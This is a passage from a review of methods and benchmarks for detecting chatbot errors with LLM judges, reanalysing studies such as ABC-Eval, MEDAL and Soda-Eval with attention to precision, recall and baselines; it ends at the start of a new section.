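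No one has yet tested the five types as labels. Panda has built only one of four planned tests, in which a system checks whether a draft message contradicts the record. The test's items fall into three groups: drafts that contradict the record, drafts that agree with it, and hard negatives. The annotators' kappa of 0.85 is for this simpler task and was measured after they had resolved their disagreements. Panda works for MindTwin, a company that makes a memory system of this kind.

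### The Lisbon conversation under three lists

The table applies ABC-Eval, MEDAL and VISTA to turns 4 and 8 of the Lisbon conversation, assuming the chatbot answered from a city guide that describes the bridge but doesn't give its opening date.

| List | Turn 4: the bridge opened in 1986 | Turn 8: "the strong coffee you two love" | Turn 8: "when I lived in Lisbon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Eval | Fact contradiction | Partner contradiction | Self-contradiction |
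| MEDAL | Non-factual | Incoherent | Incoherent |
| VISTA | Lacking evidence | Lacking evidence or out of scope | Contradicted |

ABC-Eval and MEDAL label turn 4 according to the real date, but VISTA labels it according to the guide. VISTA would label the correct date, 1966, "lacking evidence" too, and would label the wrong date "contradicted" only if the guide gave the correct one. VISTA therefore suits a developer who wants a chatbot to stick to its documents, but it is less useful for measuring how often a chatbot misleads people.

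In turn 8, ABC-Eval records two errors and MEDAL one. VISTA should catch the claim about living in Lisbon, because its store would contain the chatbot's earlier statement that it had never been to Portugal. But the store holds only claims from the chatbot's turns, so it would not include Dana's remark about not drinking coffee. By default, the steps that check and categorise claims aren't given the dialogue history either. The partner contradiction would then look like an ordinary unsupported claim about Dana's tastes.

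### Does a list help the model?

One way to use a list is to put it in the detector's prompt. Mayr and colleagues did this for ChatChecker, which tests chatbots by simulating users and looking for breakdowns. They started from Higashinaka's taxonomy and added nine error types for chatbots that carry out tasks, such as failing to update a booking or to recognise a request they can't handle. The model writes out its reasoning, scores the turn from 0 (complete breakdown) to 1 (seamless), and lists every error type that applies.

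They compared this prompt with an earlier one by Ghassel's group that had no list, using data from the fifth breakdown challenge. "Possible breakdowns" counted as breakdowns. These are the results for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model:

| Data | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | No list | 74% | 73% | 0.73 | 65% |
| English | With list | 72% | 82% | 0.76 | 67% |
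| Japanese | No list | 87% | 72% | 0.79 | 82% |
| Japanese | With list | 83% | 84% | 0.83 | 84% |

With the list, the model flagged more turns, so it found more of the breakdowns but also raised more false alarms. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo also gained recall on both datasets. The English improvement is less convincing than the Japanese one. The figures imply that about 65% of the English turns were breakdowns, so flagging every turn would have given an F1 of 0.79, higher than either prompt achieved. English specificity also fell from about 50% to below 40%. In the Japanese data, just under half of the turns were breakdowns, and recall rose much more than precision fell.

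Even in that case, the list may not account for all of the improvement, because the new prompt also required a fixed output format and asked the model to name the errors, and Mayr and colleagues tested these changes together. Naming the errors was much harder than noticing them. On 2,200 Japanese turns that people had marked as breakdowns, GPT-4o named exactly the right set of types 19% of the time and at least one correct type 53% of the time. It named 1.7 types per breakdown on average, compared with the annotators' 1.1.

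Results from Ghassel and colleagues suggest that other details of the prompt can matter more than the list. Their 2025 prompt has no list and defines a breakdown in one sentence as an utterance so incoherent, irrelevant or disruptive that the user can't continue smoothly. With this prompt, GPT-4o reached 81.4% accuracy on the English data and an F1 of 0.86 for breakdowns. Its accuracy was about 14 percentage points higher than with ChatChecker's prompt, which includes the list, and 16 points higher than with the earlier prompt without one. Differences in wording, model version or data processing could all have contributed.

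Ghassel and colleagues also tried adding labelled examples. Two borderline cases, on which 60–70% of annotators had agreed, raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 83.5%, while two clear cases raised it to 82.7%. A list of error types may be worth including in a prompt if a missed error is worse than a false alarm, but there is only weak evidence that it makes the model better at telling good turns from bad ones.

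### Unstable borders

The border between common sense and fact depends on how many people know something. ABC-Eval separates "common knowledge" from "encyclopedic or expert knowledge", but a claim that Lisbon is in Spain would contradict common knowledge in Portugal and perhaps only encyclopedic knowledge elsewhere. Language models also have trouble with this distinction. In the 2023 test by Finch and colleagues, a chatbot told a student that a dormitory called MLAO was the largest in Chicago. ChatGPT, asked about common sense, flagged the reply, saying that Chicago has no dormitory of that name. Finch and colleagues counted this as a mistake because such an obscure fact isn't common sense, so a detector can be marked wrong for its choice of label even when it finds something wrong with a turn.

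The lists differ even more in how they classify unfounded assumptions. These count as commonsense violations in the instructions that Finch and colleagues wrote for ChatGPT, have their own label in Soda-Eval, and would often be labeled "lacking evidence" in VISTA.

Contradiction and incoherence are hard to separate because a reply that ignores an earlier statement often also conflicts with it. If Dana says she doesn't drink coffee and the chatbot asks how she takes it, the question could count as ignoring her statement or contradicting it. ABC-Eval has separate labels for ignoring the user and contradicting the user, while Soda-Eval puts both under "coherence".

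Merging categories can change a detector's score a great deal. Suppose a test set contains 50 contradictions and 150 replies that ignore the user, and a detector finds 20 of the contradictions and 135 of the other replies. Its recall for contradictions is 40%. If both types count as "incoherent", the same output has a recall of 155 out of 200, or 78%. The second figure is of little use to someone who wants to catch contradictions.

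Error rates are also hard to compare across papers. Mendonça and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's dialogues with those of the older chatbots in ABC-Eval, and reported rates of 48% for relevance problems and 28% for commonsense problems in the older chatbots. Finch and colleagues had reported irrelevant content in about 10–20% of the same chatbots' turns and commonsense errors in 15–20%. The two groups must have combined or counted the labels differently, so some of the apparent progress since the older chatbots may come from that difference.

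Even labels for the same turns can change with the instructions. Lewis and colleagues had 227 turns from four existing datasets labelled again, claim by claim, and the new labels disagreed with the originals on 26% of them. Most of these disagreements, 52 turns, were over turns originally labelled as supported by the evidence, in which the new annotators found something it did not support. Of those 52, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims, and the other 18 contained opinions or expressions of uncertainty, which may count as harmless under one set of instructions and unverifiable under another.

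## The first test of a general chat model, 2023

A general chat model could fill some of these gaps, because it can follow a written definition of an error without training on thousands of examples. In 2023, Finch and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They knew of no earlier study that had used a GPT model to label chatbot behaviour. They used the 1,634 ABC-Eval turns from 108 conversations that had two sets of human labels.

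ChatGPT had to look for nine behaviours. Four were the errors in the Lisbon conversation, and the other five were showing empathy, lacking empathy, repeating something, ignoring the user and being irrelevant.

### The prompt

Each prompt asked about one behaviour in one turn. For the bridge in turn 4 of the Lisbon conversation, it would contain these parts, in this order:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
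| Dialogue context | Turns 1 to 3, numbered, with Dana as "Speaker 1" and the chatbot as "Speaker 2" |
| Question | "Does this response include an incorrect fact" |
| Target turn | Turn 4, which says that the bridge opened in 1986 |
| Definition | What counts as an incorrect fact, and what doesn't, such as preferences and predictions |
| Reasoning | An instruction to explain the answer first |
| Decision | An instruction to finish with "Decision: [YES]" or "Decision: [NO]" |

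Any decision other than "yes" counted as a no. With nine behaviours and 1,634 turns, the whole test needed 14,706 prompts.

Finch and colleagues worked out the details of their method on the conversations ABC-Eval uses to train annotators. They first asked ChatGPT to label every chatbot turn in a whole dialogue, but it often labeled only some of them. Having it label one turn at a time solved this.

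The instructions written for people also worked badly. Finch and colleagues removed the parts that ChatGPT seemed to misunderstand and added more detail about each behaviour. They left the worked examples out of the final prompt because these made ChatGPT's labels worse, although they had helped the human annotators. This result may be specific to those examples or to GPT-3.5, since two borderline examples later helped GPT-4o detect breakdowns.

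Finally, Finch and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. They chose 0 because at higher temperatures ChatGPT gave different verdicts on the same turn and its labels were less accurate. They based all these decisions on only three short conversations per label, and a different set might have led to a different prompt.

### How well ChatGPT did

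The table shows ChatGPT's results for the four errors, averaged over comparisons with each annotator. All F1 scores are for the positive class. The human score comes from comparing one annotator with the other. The classifiers are specialised models that Finch and colleagues ran on the same turns.

| Error | ChatGPT precision | ChatGPT recall | ChatGPT F1 | Classifier F1 | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
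| Commonsense violation | 43.8% | 29.1% | 0.349 | none available | 0.556 |
| Incorrect fact | 37.7% | 44.9% | 0.410 | 0.159 | 0.678 |
| Self-contradiction | 14.6% | 35.9% | 0.207 | 0.311 | 0.443 |
| Partner contradiction | 27.2% | 14.2% | 0.186 | none available | 0.488 |

ChatGPT missed more than half of every kind of error, and most of its flags were wrong. Its F1 score came closest to the human score on common sense and facts, at about 60% of it, and was furthest below it on partner contradictions, at less than 40%.

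ChatGPT's F1 of 0.35 for commonsense errors is weaker than it looks, because these errors were so frequent that flagging every turn would have scored about 0.34. For partner contradictions, ChatGPT scored 0.19 and flagging every turn would have scored 0.17. ChatGPT still did better than guessing, since its commonsense flags were right about twice as often as random flags would have been. Correcting for chance makes the differences clearer. Calculated from the published counts, the kappa between ChatGPT and the annotators is about 0.36 for facts, 0.22 for common sense and 0.13 for each kind of contradiction.

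Accuracy gives a much more flattering picture, until one compares it with a detector that never flags anything:

| Error | Turns flagged by a human | Turns flagged by ChatGPT | Accuracy of never flagging | ChatGPT accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense violation | 333 | 219 | 79.6% | 78.0% | 81.9% |
| Incorrect fact | 122 | 146 | 92.5% | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Self-contradiction | 101 | 250 | 93.8% | 83.0% | 93.1% |
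| Partner contradiction | 151 | 79 | 90.8% | 88.5% | 90.5% |

The silent detector scores higher than ChatGPT on all four errors. On the two kinds of contradiction, it also scores higher than one human annotator judged against the other. These figures give little support to Finch and colleagues' view that ChatGPT's accuracy was promising for the behaviours that had no specialised classifier.

ChatGPT's error counts would also have misled a developer trying to find a chatbot's main weakness. ChatGPT flagged self-contradiction more often than the other three errors, although the annotators found it least often. It flagged partner contradictions least often, although they were the second most common error according to the annotators.

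ChatGPT applied some labels more often than a human annotator and others less often. It labelled 696 turns as ignoring the user, about four times as many as the annotator did, but labelled only 146 as showing empathy, compared with the annotator's 618. A single adjustment to the prompt, such as asking the model to be more cautious, would therefore have improved some labels and made others worse.

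### Comparison with the specialised classifiers

The baseline for detecting factual errors was a pipeline in the style of DialFact. It retrieved three Wikipedia documents for each person, place or thing named in the turn and selected the ten most relevant sentences. If the turn shared enough words with these sentences to count as a factual claim, a trained classifier compared the turn with each sentence. ChatGPT used only what it had learned in training, without retrieved documents, but its F1 score was more than twice as high.

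The pipeline flagged a turn if the classifier found a conflict with any of the ten sentences, so one misjudged sentence was enough to cause a false alarm. This rule probably hurt the pipeline's performance, and only 12% of its flags were correct. ChatGPT's better result is therefore weak evidence that a model does better without sources than with them.

The classifier trained on DECODE detected self-contradictions better than ChatGPT did. It found 49% of them, compared with ChatGPT's 36%, and raised fewer false alarms. Its F1 was about 50% higher, and its advantage in accuracy was statistically significant against both annotators' labels, though Finch and colleagues call the difference between the two models slight.

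The test may have understated how good the classifier was. One of the four chatbots used a DECODE classifier to choose its replies, so the contradictions left in its conversations were mostly ones that such a classifier had already missed and would probably miss again.

### Where ChatGPT's reasoning went wrong

Because the prompt asked for an explanation, Finch and colleagues could look for the causes of the mistakes. They chose 40 turns for each behaviour on which ChatGPT and the annotators disagreed, 360 in all, and assigned each to one of 17 failure types. These are the ten most common:

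| Failure type | What ChatGPT did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | Misjudged an ordinary human situation | 83 |
| History forgetfulness | Missed something said earlier | 51 |
| Definition mismatch | Stretched the behaviour beyond its definition | 51 |
| Selective attention | Overlooked part of a turn that contained several ideas | 33 |
| Disassociated context | Mixed up the order of the conversation | 28 |
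| Semantic relatedness | Misjudged how similar two ideas were | 19 |
| Conversation norms | Misjudged what is a normal way to continue a conversation | 17 |
| Mutual exclusion | Misjudged whether two things could both be true | 13 |
| Role confusion | Attributed a statement to the wrong speaker | 13 |
| Misidentification | Misunderstood what a speaker meant | 13 |

The other seven types account for 39 cases. In seven of these, the explanation pointed one way and the decision the other.

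"Inexperience" mostly means a lack of common sense. In one conversation, a student says they have no trip planned but might go somewhere soon, and the chatbot replies, "Have a wonderful trip! I'll see you soon!" ChatGPT accepted this as a polite and friendly answer, on the grounds that people often wish someone a good trip before that person has planned one.

ChatGPT showed a similar gap when it found no contradiction in what another chatbot had said. The chatbot says it has never heard of the singer Doja Cat and asks whether she has any albums. When the student names one, the chatbot immediately calls it amazing and praises its distinct sound. To see the contradiction, ChatGPT would have had to recognise that someone who has just learned of a singer can't already have an opinion of her album.

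ChatGPT made other mistakes because it lost track of the conversation. In one dialogue, a student mentions having a younger brother, and a few turns later the chatbot asks whether the student is the older of the two. ChatGPT was judging repetition, and wrote that this was a new question which nobody had answered yet. The same oversight would make it miss a partner contradiction.

Confusing the speakers can produce a false alarm instead. In one dialogue, a student says that things are opening up again after the pandemic, and the chatbot asks how long it will be until the pandemic is completely over. ChatGPT attributed the student's remark to the chatbot and concluded that the chatbot had contradicted itself.

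ChatGPT also applied the definitions too broadly, as when it treated the obscure fact about the MLAO dormitory as common sense. In six cases it applied a definition too narrowly. For example, any one of several signs is enough to meet the definition of empathy, but ChatGPT rejected a sympathetic reply about schoolwork because it offered no reassurance or support.

Finch and colleagues' counts suggest that poor knowledge of the world mattered as much as poor handling of the context, which they name as the main cause of error. The four error types they discuss under context total 125 cases, and the four under knowledge of the world total 132. The difference matters for improving a detector, because rearranging the conversation in the prompt can help with context errors but does little for errors about the world.

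The counts are an imperfect guide to the four errors because they cover all nine behaviours, with the same number of cases for each, so more than half the cases come from other labels, such as empathy and relevance. The analysis also assumes that the written reasoning shows why ChatGPT reached its verdict, which may not always be true, and that the annotators were right whenever they disagreed with ChatGPT.

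### What the annotators' disagreements mean for the scores

That last assumption is doubtful for some labels. The two annotators flagged an average of 101 self-contradictions each, but their F1 of 0.44 means they both flagged only about 45 turns. Finch and colleagues didn't have a third person settle the disagreements because they considered many of these judgements open to interpretation.

The human score is therefore a useful comparison but not an upper limit. At least one of the two annotators flagged about 157 turns as self-contradictions. A detector that flagged exactly those turns would have an average F1 of 0.78 against the two annotators, far above the human score of 0.44. If many of the disagreements arose because one annotator overlooked an earlier statement, a model could beat the human score just by missing fewer such statements than a single annotator does.

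Noisy labels could also make ChatGPT look worse than it was, since some of its false alarms may be errors that one annotator missed. Based on the published figures, up to 88% of its flags for commonsense violations could match a flag by at least one annotator, so its true precision might be much higher than 44%. For self-contradictions, the figure is at most 29%, because at least 177 of ChatGPT's 250 flags were on turns where neither annotator saw a self-contradiction. ChatGPT was most likely wrong about nearly all of those.

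### Costs and suggested remedies

ChatGPT was far cheaper than human annotators, at about $0.02 to check one dialogue for one behaviour. Finch and colleagues put the human cost at $0.29 for either kind of contradiction, $0.92 for commonsense violations and $1.96 for factual errors. They calculated the human figures by dividing the payment for each annotation task by its number of labels. They seem not to have done this for factual errors, because the ABC-Eval payment list gives $1.96 for a task with two labels, which would make the figure $0.98. With that correction, checking a dialogue for all four errors cost $0.08 with ChatGPT and $2.48 with one human annotator, about 30 times as much.

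These dialogues had only about 30 turns. Each prompt repeats the conversation up to the target turn, so doubling the length of a dialogue doubles the number of prompts and roughly doubles the average history in each one. The total amount of history the model processes therefore grows about fourfold.

Finch and colleagues suggested three remedies but did not test them:

- **A shorter context window.** The detector sees only the last few turns. They recommended this for behaviours that depend on what the user has just said, such as ignoring the user or lacking empathy.
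- **Turn pairing.** The detector compares the target turn with one earlier part of the conversation at a time. They recommended this for repetition and both kinds of contradiction.
- **Examples of the model's own mistakes.** The prompt includes cases like those in the error analysis, taken from conversations outside the test set.

In the Lisbon conversation, pairing turn 8 with turn 1 would put the remark about coffee next to the sentence that conflicts with it, while a window of four turns would leave that sentence out.

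Turn pairing works much like the turn-by-turn DECODE classifier, and it also loses the surrounding context. It gives the detector more chances to be wrong, too. If the detector had an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting a conflict in each harmless pair, a chatbot turn with 14 earlier turns by the same speaker would have a 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%, chance of a false alarm.

### A rerun with GPT-4o, and the end of the original model

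In *Dialogue You Can Trust* (2024), Ebubechukwu, Takeuchi and colleagues gave the same dialogues and prompts to GPT-4o. It detected self-contradictions significantly more accurately than GPT-3.5, with accuracy close to the human annotators'. The models' differences on the other three errors were not statistically significant, though GPT-3.5 was slightly ahead on factual errors and partner contradictions.

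The improvement on self-contradictions is probably real, but the comparison with people favors the model. Ebubechukwu and colleagues reported only accuracy, and they counted the model as correct whenever the two annotators disagreed. Under this rule, a detector that never flagged anything would be about 97% accurate on self-contradictions, since it would be wrong only on the roughly 45 turns that both annotators had flagged. The annotators' accuracy, calculated without this allowance, was 93%. The rerun also changed both the model and the temperature, which went from 0 to 0.8.

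Nobody can now repeat the original test exactly, because in September 2024 OpenAI shut down the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo used in the study, according to the company's *Deprecations* page. Finch and colleagues had mentioned this risk when they chose a model available only through a paid service. In November 2026, OpenAI also listed the remaining general versions of GPT-4o for shutdown in January 2027, with a GPT-6 model as the replacement.

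The 2023 scores come from a model that has long been superseded, so they don't show what current models can do. The study's lasting value is in its design and list of failure types. It used real conversations, asked about one error in one turn at a time, and reported precision and recall beside a human score on the same turns. Later researchers have kept using its categories. For example, *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) used definitions much like those in the 2023 prompt to check whether a language model could describe error types itself. The model produced "misunderstanding" where the reference definition was for a partner contradiction, and "inconsistent reasoning" where it was for a commonsense violation.

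## Commonsense violations, from GPT-4 to reasoning models

A judge can often spot a commonsense violation using only everyday knowledge, without a reference text or much dialogue context. Even so, GPT-3.5 had a positive-class F1 of 0.35 in 2023, little better than a baseline that flags every turn. Later tests used stronger judges, but also conversations written by stronger chatbots, which make fewer obvious mistakes.

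### Why older test conversations mislead

By 2024, LLM judges were doing well on the standard collections of rated dialogues. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, argued that these results were weak evidence of how well LLMs could judge newer chatbots. Most of the dialogues came from older systems whose bad replies are easy to recognise. The ratings also covered qualities such as fluency and relevance, which newer chatbots rarely lack. In one example, someone who chats with clients online is asked what service they provide. The older chatbot Mitsuku answered "Is there only one?", and GPT-4 gave this 2 out of 5 for relevance. Answers from Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 both got 5.

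For a harder test, they took 100 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written for the SODA collection. Three members of their lab marked each dialogue for fluency, coherence and common sense. They found no fluency problems, so fluency could no longer separate good dialogues from bad ones.

The table shows how closely the judges' commonsense scores correlated with the majority label. G-Eval and LLM-Eval are prompting methods from earlier research.

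| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, which averages 20 answers | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LLM-Eval, which asks for a score from 1 to 100 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| The annotators' own guidelines | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Even the best correlation, 0.43, means that GPT-4's scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the labels. Both the small and large versions of Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.02 when using the annotators' guidelines. For overall quality, LLM-Eval's correlation with people's ratings was 0.71 on one of the older collections, but only 0.38 on the SODA dialogues with GPT-4 as the judge.

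GPT-4 missed some commonsense violations and reported others that weren't there. In one dialogue, a speaker plans to move back to their home country and then reassures their partner that "it's not like we're moving to different countries." The annotators marked the dialogue as lacking both coherence and common sense, but GPT-4 found nothing wrong and gave it 5 out of 5. In another, a speaker asks for advice on patenting a catalytic converter they have invented. GPT-4 reported a serious commonsense problem because the catalytic converter is not a new invention. That is true, but Mendonça and colleagues counted the verdict as wrong because the history of car parts isn't common sense.

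### Soda-Eval: 122,648 labels from GPT-4

Mendonça and colleagues used GPT-4 to annotate the 122,648 turns in *Soda-Eval*, and it flagged no problems in about three quarters of them. Annotating a turn cost less than one cent, compared with an estimated 30 cents for a human annotator.

People accepted 86% of the GPT-4 labels they checked, but this figure is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 detects commonsense violations. It covers only 200 turns and combines all the error types. Three people checked each turn, and their individual acceptance rates ranged from 77% to 91%. Because they judged verdicts GPT-4 had already given rather than searching for errors themselves, the check gives no estimate of recall.

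In a second check, five people rated 100 turns from 1 to 5, then saw GPT-4's list of problems and could change their ratings. They changed ratings only where GPT-4 had reported a problem, and mostly lowered them. Their average correlation with GPT-4's ratings rose from 0.73 to 0.82. The list may have helped them notice errors they had overlooked, or it may simply have influenced them. Showing some raters a list of invented problems would have helped separate these explanations.

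Mendonça and colleagues also used GPT-4's labels to test and train smaller models. Without extra training, the best one, Llama 3 8B, had a correlation of only 0.30 with GPT-4's ratings. Training on about 86,000 labelled turns raised Phi-3-mini's correlation from 0.30 to 0.59. People who read a sample of the models' explanations found that the reported problems were usually real, but that the models missed many problems with coherence and common sense. Much larger models also had low recall in later tests.

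### Choosing the sensible phrase and finding the absurd one

In *CORECODE* (2024), Shi, You and colleagues added commonsense errors to Chinese conversations. Workers rewrote a phrase from a dialogue twice, once changing only a word or two and once changing as much as possible. Each version had to be fluent but conflict with common sense in that dialogue. The dataset has 153,574 such phrases for 19,700 dialogues.

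In one of its tasks, the model is given a dialogue with a phrase removed and has to choose between the original phrase and the two absurd versions. In another, the dialogue contains one of the absurd versions, and the model has to find and copy it.

| Model | Chose the sensible phrase | Found the absurd phrase: word overlap (F1) | Found the absurd phrase: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 89.6% | 0.104 | 2.1% |
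| ChatGLM2-6B | 81.8% | 0.029 | 0.1% |

F1 here measures how many words the model's answer shares with the planted phrase, so it is not comparable with the F1 scores for flagged turns. Guessing would have scored about 33% on the first task.

The contrast suggests that the models had much of the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it when they had to find the error themselves. The scoring exaggerates the gap, though, because a model that quoted a whole sentence or added an explanation would lose marks even if it had found the right place. The dialogues also average 19 turns, so a model has many phrases to choose from.

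CORECODE has two other limits as a test of error detection. Every dialogue in the second task contains an error, so the task doesn't measure false alarms on sensible dialogues. Also, almost all the errors concern objects and events. Only 26 of the 76,787 annotations concern social norms, although misjudging ordinary human situations was ChatGPT's most common failure in the 2023 study by Finch and colleagues.

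### Did GPT-4o outperform people?

The 2024 rerun of that study with GPT-4o seems to tell a more hopeful story. According to Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, it found GPT-4o good at judging facts and common sense but weak on redundancy and self-contradiction. The abstract by Ebubechukwu and colleagues does make these claims, but the paper's detailed results support only the one about common sense:

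| Error | Highest average accuracy | GPT-4o compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense violation | GPT-4o | More accurate (p < 0.001) |
| Incorrect fact | People | Less accurate (p < 0.001) |
| Self-contradiction | People, narrowly | No significant difference (p = 0.52) |
| Partner contradiction | GPT-3.5 | No significant difference (p = 0.23) |
| Redundancy | All three similar | No significant difference (p = 0.70) |

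The paper's conclusion also describes these as strengths and weaknesses of GPT-4o's own responses, but this experiment tested only GPT-4o's judgments of other chatbots' turns.

The seven measures in the abstract come from two separate experiments. In the other one, GPT-4o and 33 people rated GPT-4o's replies on coherence, innovation, concreteness and contribution to the goal of the discussion. None of these four measures covers common sense. The average ratings from GPT-4o and from the people correlated at 0.87 to 0.99, but each correlation is based on at most 12 replies.

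Even GPT-4o's lead on common sense is doubtful, because the rerun counted a model as correct whenever the two annotators disagreed. Applied to the 2023 common-sense labels, this rule would give GPT-3.5 an accuracy of about 87% and a detector that never flagged anything about 89%, both above the human figure of 82%.

### MEDAL: 600 dialogues in six languages

MEDAL is a more demanding test. Mendonça and colleagues gave each of its simulated users a situation, a personality and a mood, and kept 35,927 conversations after removing faulty ones.

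For human annotation, 100 dialogues were chosen in each of the six languages (Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish) with the help of GPT-4.1's labels. The aim was a balanced mix of problem types, overall scores and chatbots, including some dialogues with no problems. The annotators had backgrounds in linguistics or computational linguistics. Two worked on each language except German and Spanish, which had one each.

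The judges were GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 with and without reasoning, and models from the Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families. Each received the annotators' guidelines and had to check a whole dialogue for every type of problem in a single answer.

All the judges were about as good as people at recognising dialogues without commonsense violations. They were much worse at finding the violations, and none reached a positive-class F1 of 0.4. Their main weakness was recall, which was far below the human level. GPT-4.1 generally missed fewer problems than the other judges, but still more than the annotators. The judges had similar difficulty with empathy. The best judges came close to human performance on factual errors, repetition and uninterpretable text.

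Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they answer. Mendonça and colleagues found that these models generally did better, mostly because of higher recall, with the largest gains on common sense and empathy. The exception was OpenAI's models, where those without reasoning performed about as well as those with it.

The table shows how uneven the benefit was. It gives the correlation between each judge's 1-to-5 ratings of overall quality and people's ratings.

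| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct and Thinking | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Only the GPT-5 row compares two settings of the same model, and reasoning made almost no difference there. In the other rows, the two models also differ in their training, and the two Gemini models are different generations. Reasoning may have caused some of the gains in those rows, but this comparison can't show how much.

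### Do the judges lack the knowledge?

A lack of knowledge about everyday life is unlikely to explain the missed violations. In one of MEDAL's French dialogues, a user has spilled coffee on a keyboard, and the chatbot suggests removing as much as possible with a spatula or a bread knife. A human annotator marked this as a lapse of common sense. GPT-5 surely has enough information about bread knives and keyboards to recognise the problem. But the advice is easy to miss because the reply is fluent and sympathetic and goes on to recommend isopropyl alcohol, a common cleaner for electronics.

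The same reply warns the user not to let water run over the inside of the keyboard for too long, which implies that a short rinse would be fine. The annotator didn't mention this, so people can overlook absurd advice too.

CORECODE's results also suggest that finding an error is harder than knowing what would make sense, at least for the models of 2023. If the reasoning models' higher recall comes from reasoning, they must already have had the knowledge, since longer reasoning can't supply facts a model never learned. The catalytic converter example shows the opposite problem, because GPT-4 applied more knowledge than the definition allowed.

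The format of MEDAL's prompt may contribute to the missed errors. A judge that has to look for every type of problem in a whole dialogue may stop at the most obvious one. In the ABC-Eval pilots, people agreed with each other more when they had fewer labels to apply at once, and this could also be true of models. Researchers could test this directly by asking each judge about common sense alone, one turn at a time, and then asking separately whether a bread knife is a sensible tool for cleaning a keyboard. If a judge answered the separate question correctly but still missed the error in the dialogue, a lack of knowledge could not explain the miss.

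### How far the labels are a matter of opinion

The other explanation is that often there is no correct answer. In one of MEDAL's Chinese dialogues, a user has just got her driving licence. The chatbot congratulates her, suggests two bars and recommends cocktails. GPT-4.1 labelled the conversation unsafe and lacking in common sense because it encouraged a new driver to drink without a safety warning, and rated it 2 out of 5. The human rating was 5, with no problems listed. Nobody says she will drive to the bar, but a cautious person might still agree with GPT-4.1.

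Definitions don't remove this uncertainty. One example of poor common sense in the guidelines for the 100 SODA dialogues was drinking coffee as a summer refreshment, but many people drink iced coffee in summer.

Agreement between MEDAL's annotators gives some idea of how often such disputes arise. With 100 dialogues per language, the published agreement figures are enough to work out how many dialogues each pair of annotators flagged for common sense:

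| Language | Krippendorff's alpha | Raw agreement | Flagged by both | Flagged by only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.56 | 97% | 2 | 3 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 96% | 3 | 4 |
| French | 0.66 | 98% | 2 | 2 |
| Portuguese | 0.42 | 91% | 4 | 9 |

Across the four languages, both annotators flagged 11 dialogues, and only one of the two flagged each of another 18. Scoring one annotator against the other gives an F1 of 0.55, well above the best judge's score. Disagreement between people lowers the score that a judge can reasonably be expected to reach, but does not explain why the judges fall short of it.

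The results for repetition support this. Annotators agreed less about repetition than about common sense in all four languages, with alphas of 0.28 to 0.40, yet the best judges nearly matched human performance on repetition. If disagreement alone caused the gap, the gap should have been at least as large for repetition.

There is also little evidence for any ranking of the judges on common sense. Annotators flagged an average of only 20 of the 400 dialogues in these four languages, so finding or missing one more violation changes a judge's recall by about 5 percentage points. The differences between languages are even less certain, because each language has only a handful of flagged dialogues.

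GPT-4.1's own labels were also unstable. Mendonça and colleagues ran it five times on the 600 dialogues and reported a standard deviation of 0.092 for its commonsense labels, compared with 0.036 for factual errors. If 0.092 is an average over dialogues with labels of 0 or 1, then roughly a fifth of the dialogues got different labels in different runs. People flagged only about 5% of the dialogues. Some of this variation in GPT-4.1's labels may reflect borderline cases, but it makes a single run a poor basis for deciding whether a particular dialogue contains an error.

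The way the dialogues were chosen probably makes the judges look better than they are. The selection relied on GPT-4.1's labels, so errors that GPT-4.1 could detect are overrepresented, as Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge. An error it missed could be included only if the dialogue was chosen for another reason. This bias may partly explain GPT-4.1's comparatively high recall, and all the judges might miss more violations in a random sample.

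### Comparing scores from different tests

In the rerun by Ebubechukwu and colleagues, GPT-4o detected commonsense violations better than people did, but in MEDAL every judge did worse than people. Much of this difference comes from how performance was measured. The accuracy of MEDAL's judges often exceeded 85% across the problem types, but at a base rate of 5%, a judge that never reported a commonsense violation would be about 95% accurate.

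The tasks also differed. GPT-4o answered one question about one turn at a time, and about 20% of the turns, which came from older chatbots, contained commonsense errors. MEDAL's judges had to find rarer errors by newer chatbots, in six languages, while also checking for other problems. Any of these differences could have made MEDAL's task harder, and neither study tested them separately.

F1 also depends on how common violations are, so comparing MEDAL's scores with GPT-3.5's F1 of 0.35 doesn't show how much judges have improved since 2023. Suppose a detector finds half of all commonsense violations and wrongly flags 5% of error-free cases. At the 2023 study's base rate of about 20%, its F1 would be 0.59. At MEDAL's base rate of 5%, it would be 0.41, because false alarms would outnumber correct flags. Flagging everything would have scored about 0.34 in the 2023 study but only about 0.10 on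 MEDAL. The newer judges may therefore be considerably better than GPT-3.5, but measuring the improvement would require running them all on the same conversations and reporting precision and recall.

The newest judges in MEDAL, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, are from 2025. Models from 2026 have shown encouraging results on other kinds of judgment. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to judge transcripts of conversations between voice models that can listen and talk at the same time. On a sample of 140 cases, Claude Opus 5 agreed with the majority of five human experts 89.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 85.0%, while the experts agreed with one another 77–88% of the time. These figures don't measure commonsense detection, and when errors are as rare as in MEDAL, a judge could reach similar raw agreement while missing most of them.

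## Incorrect facts, with and without evidence

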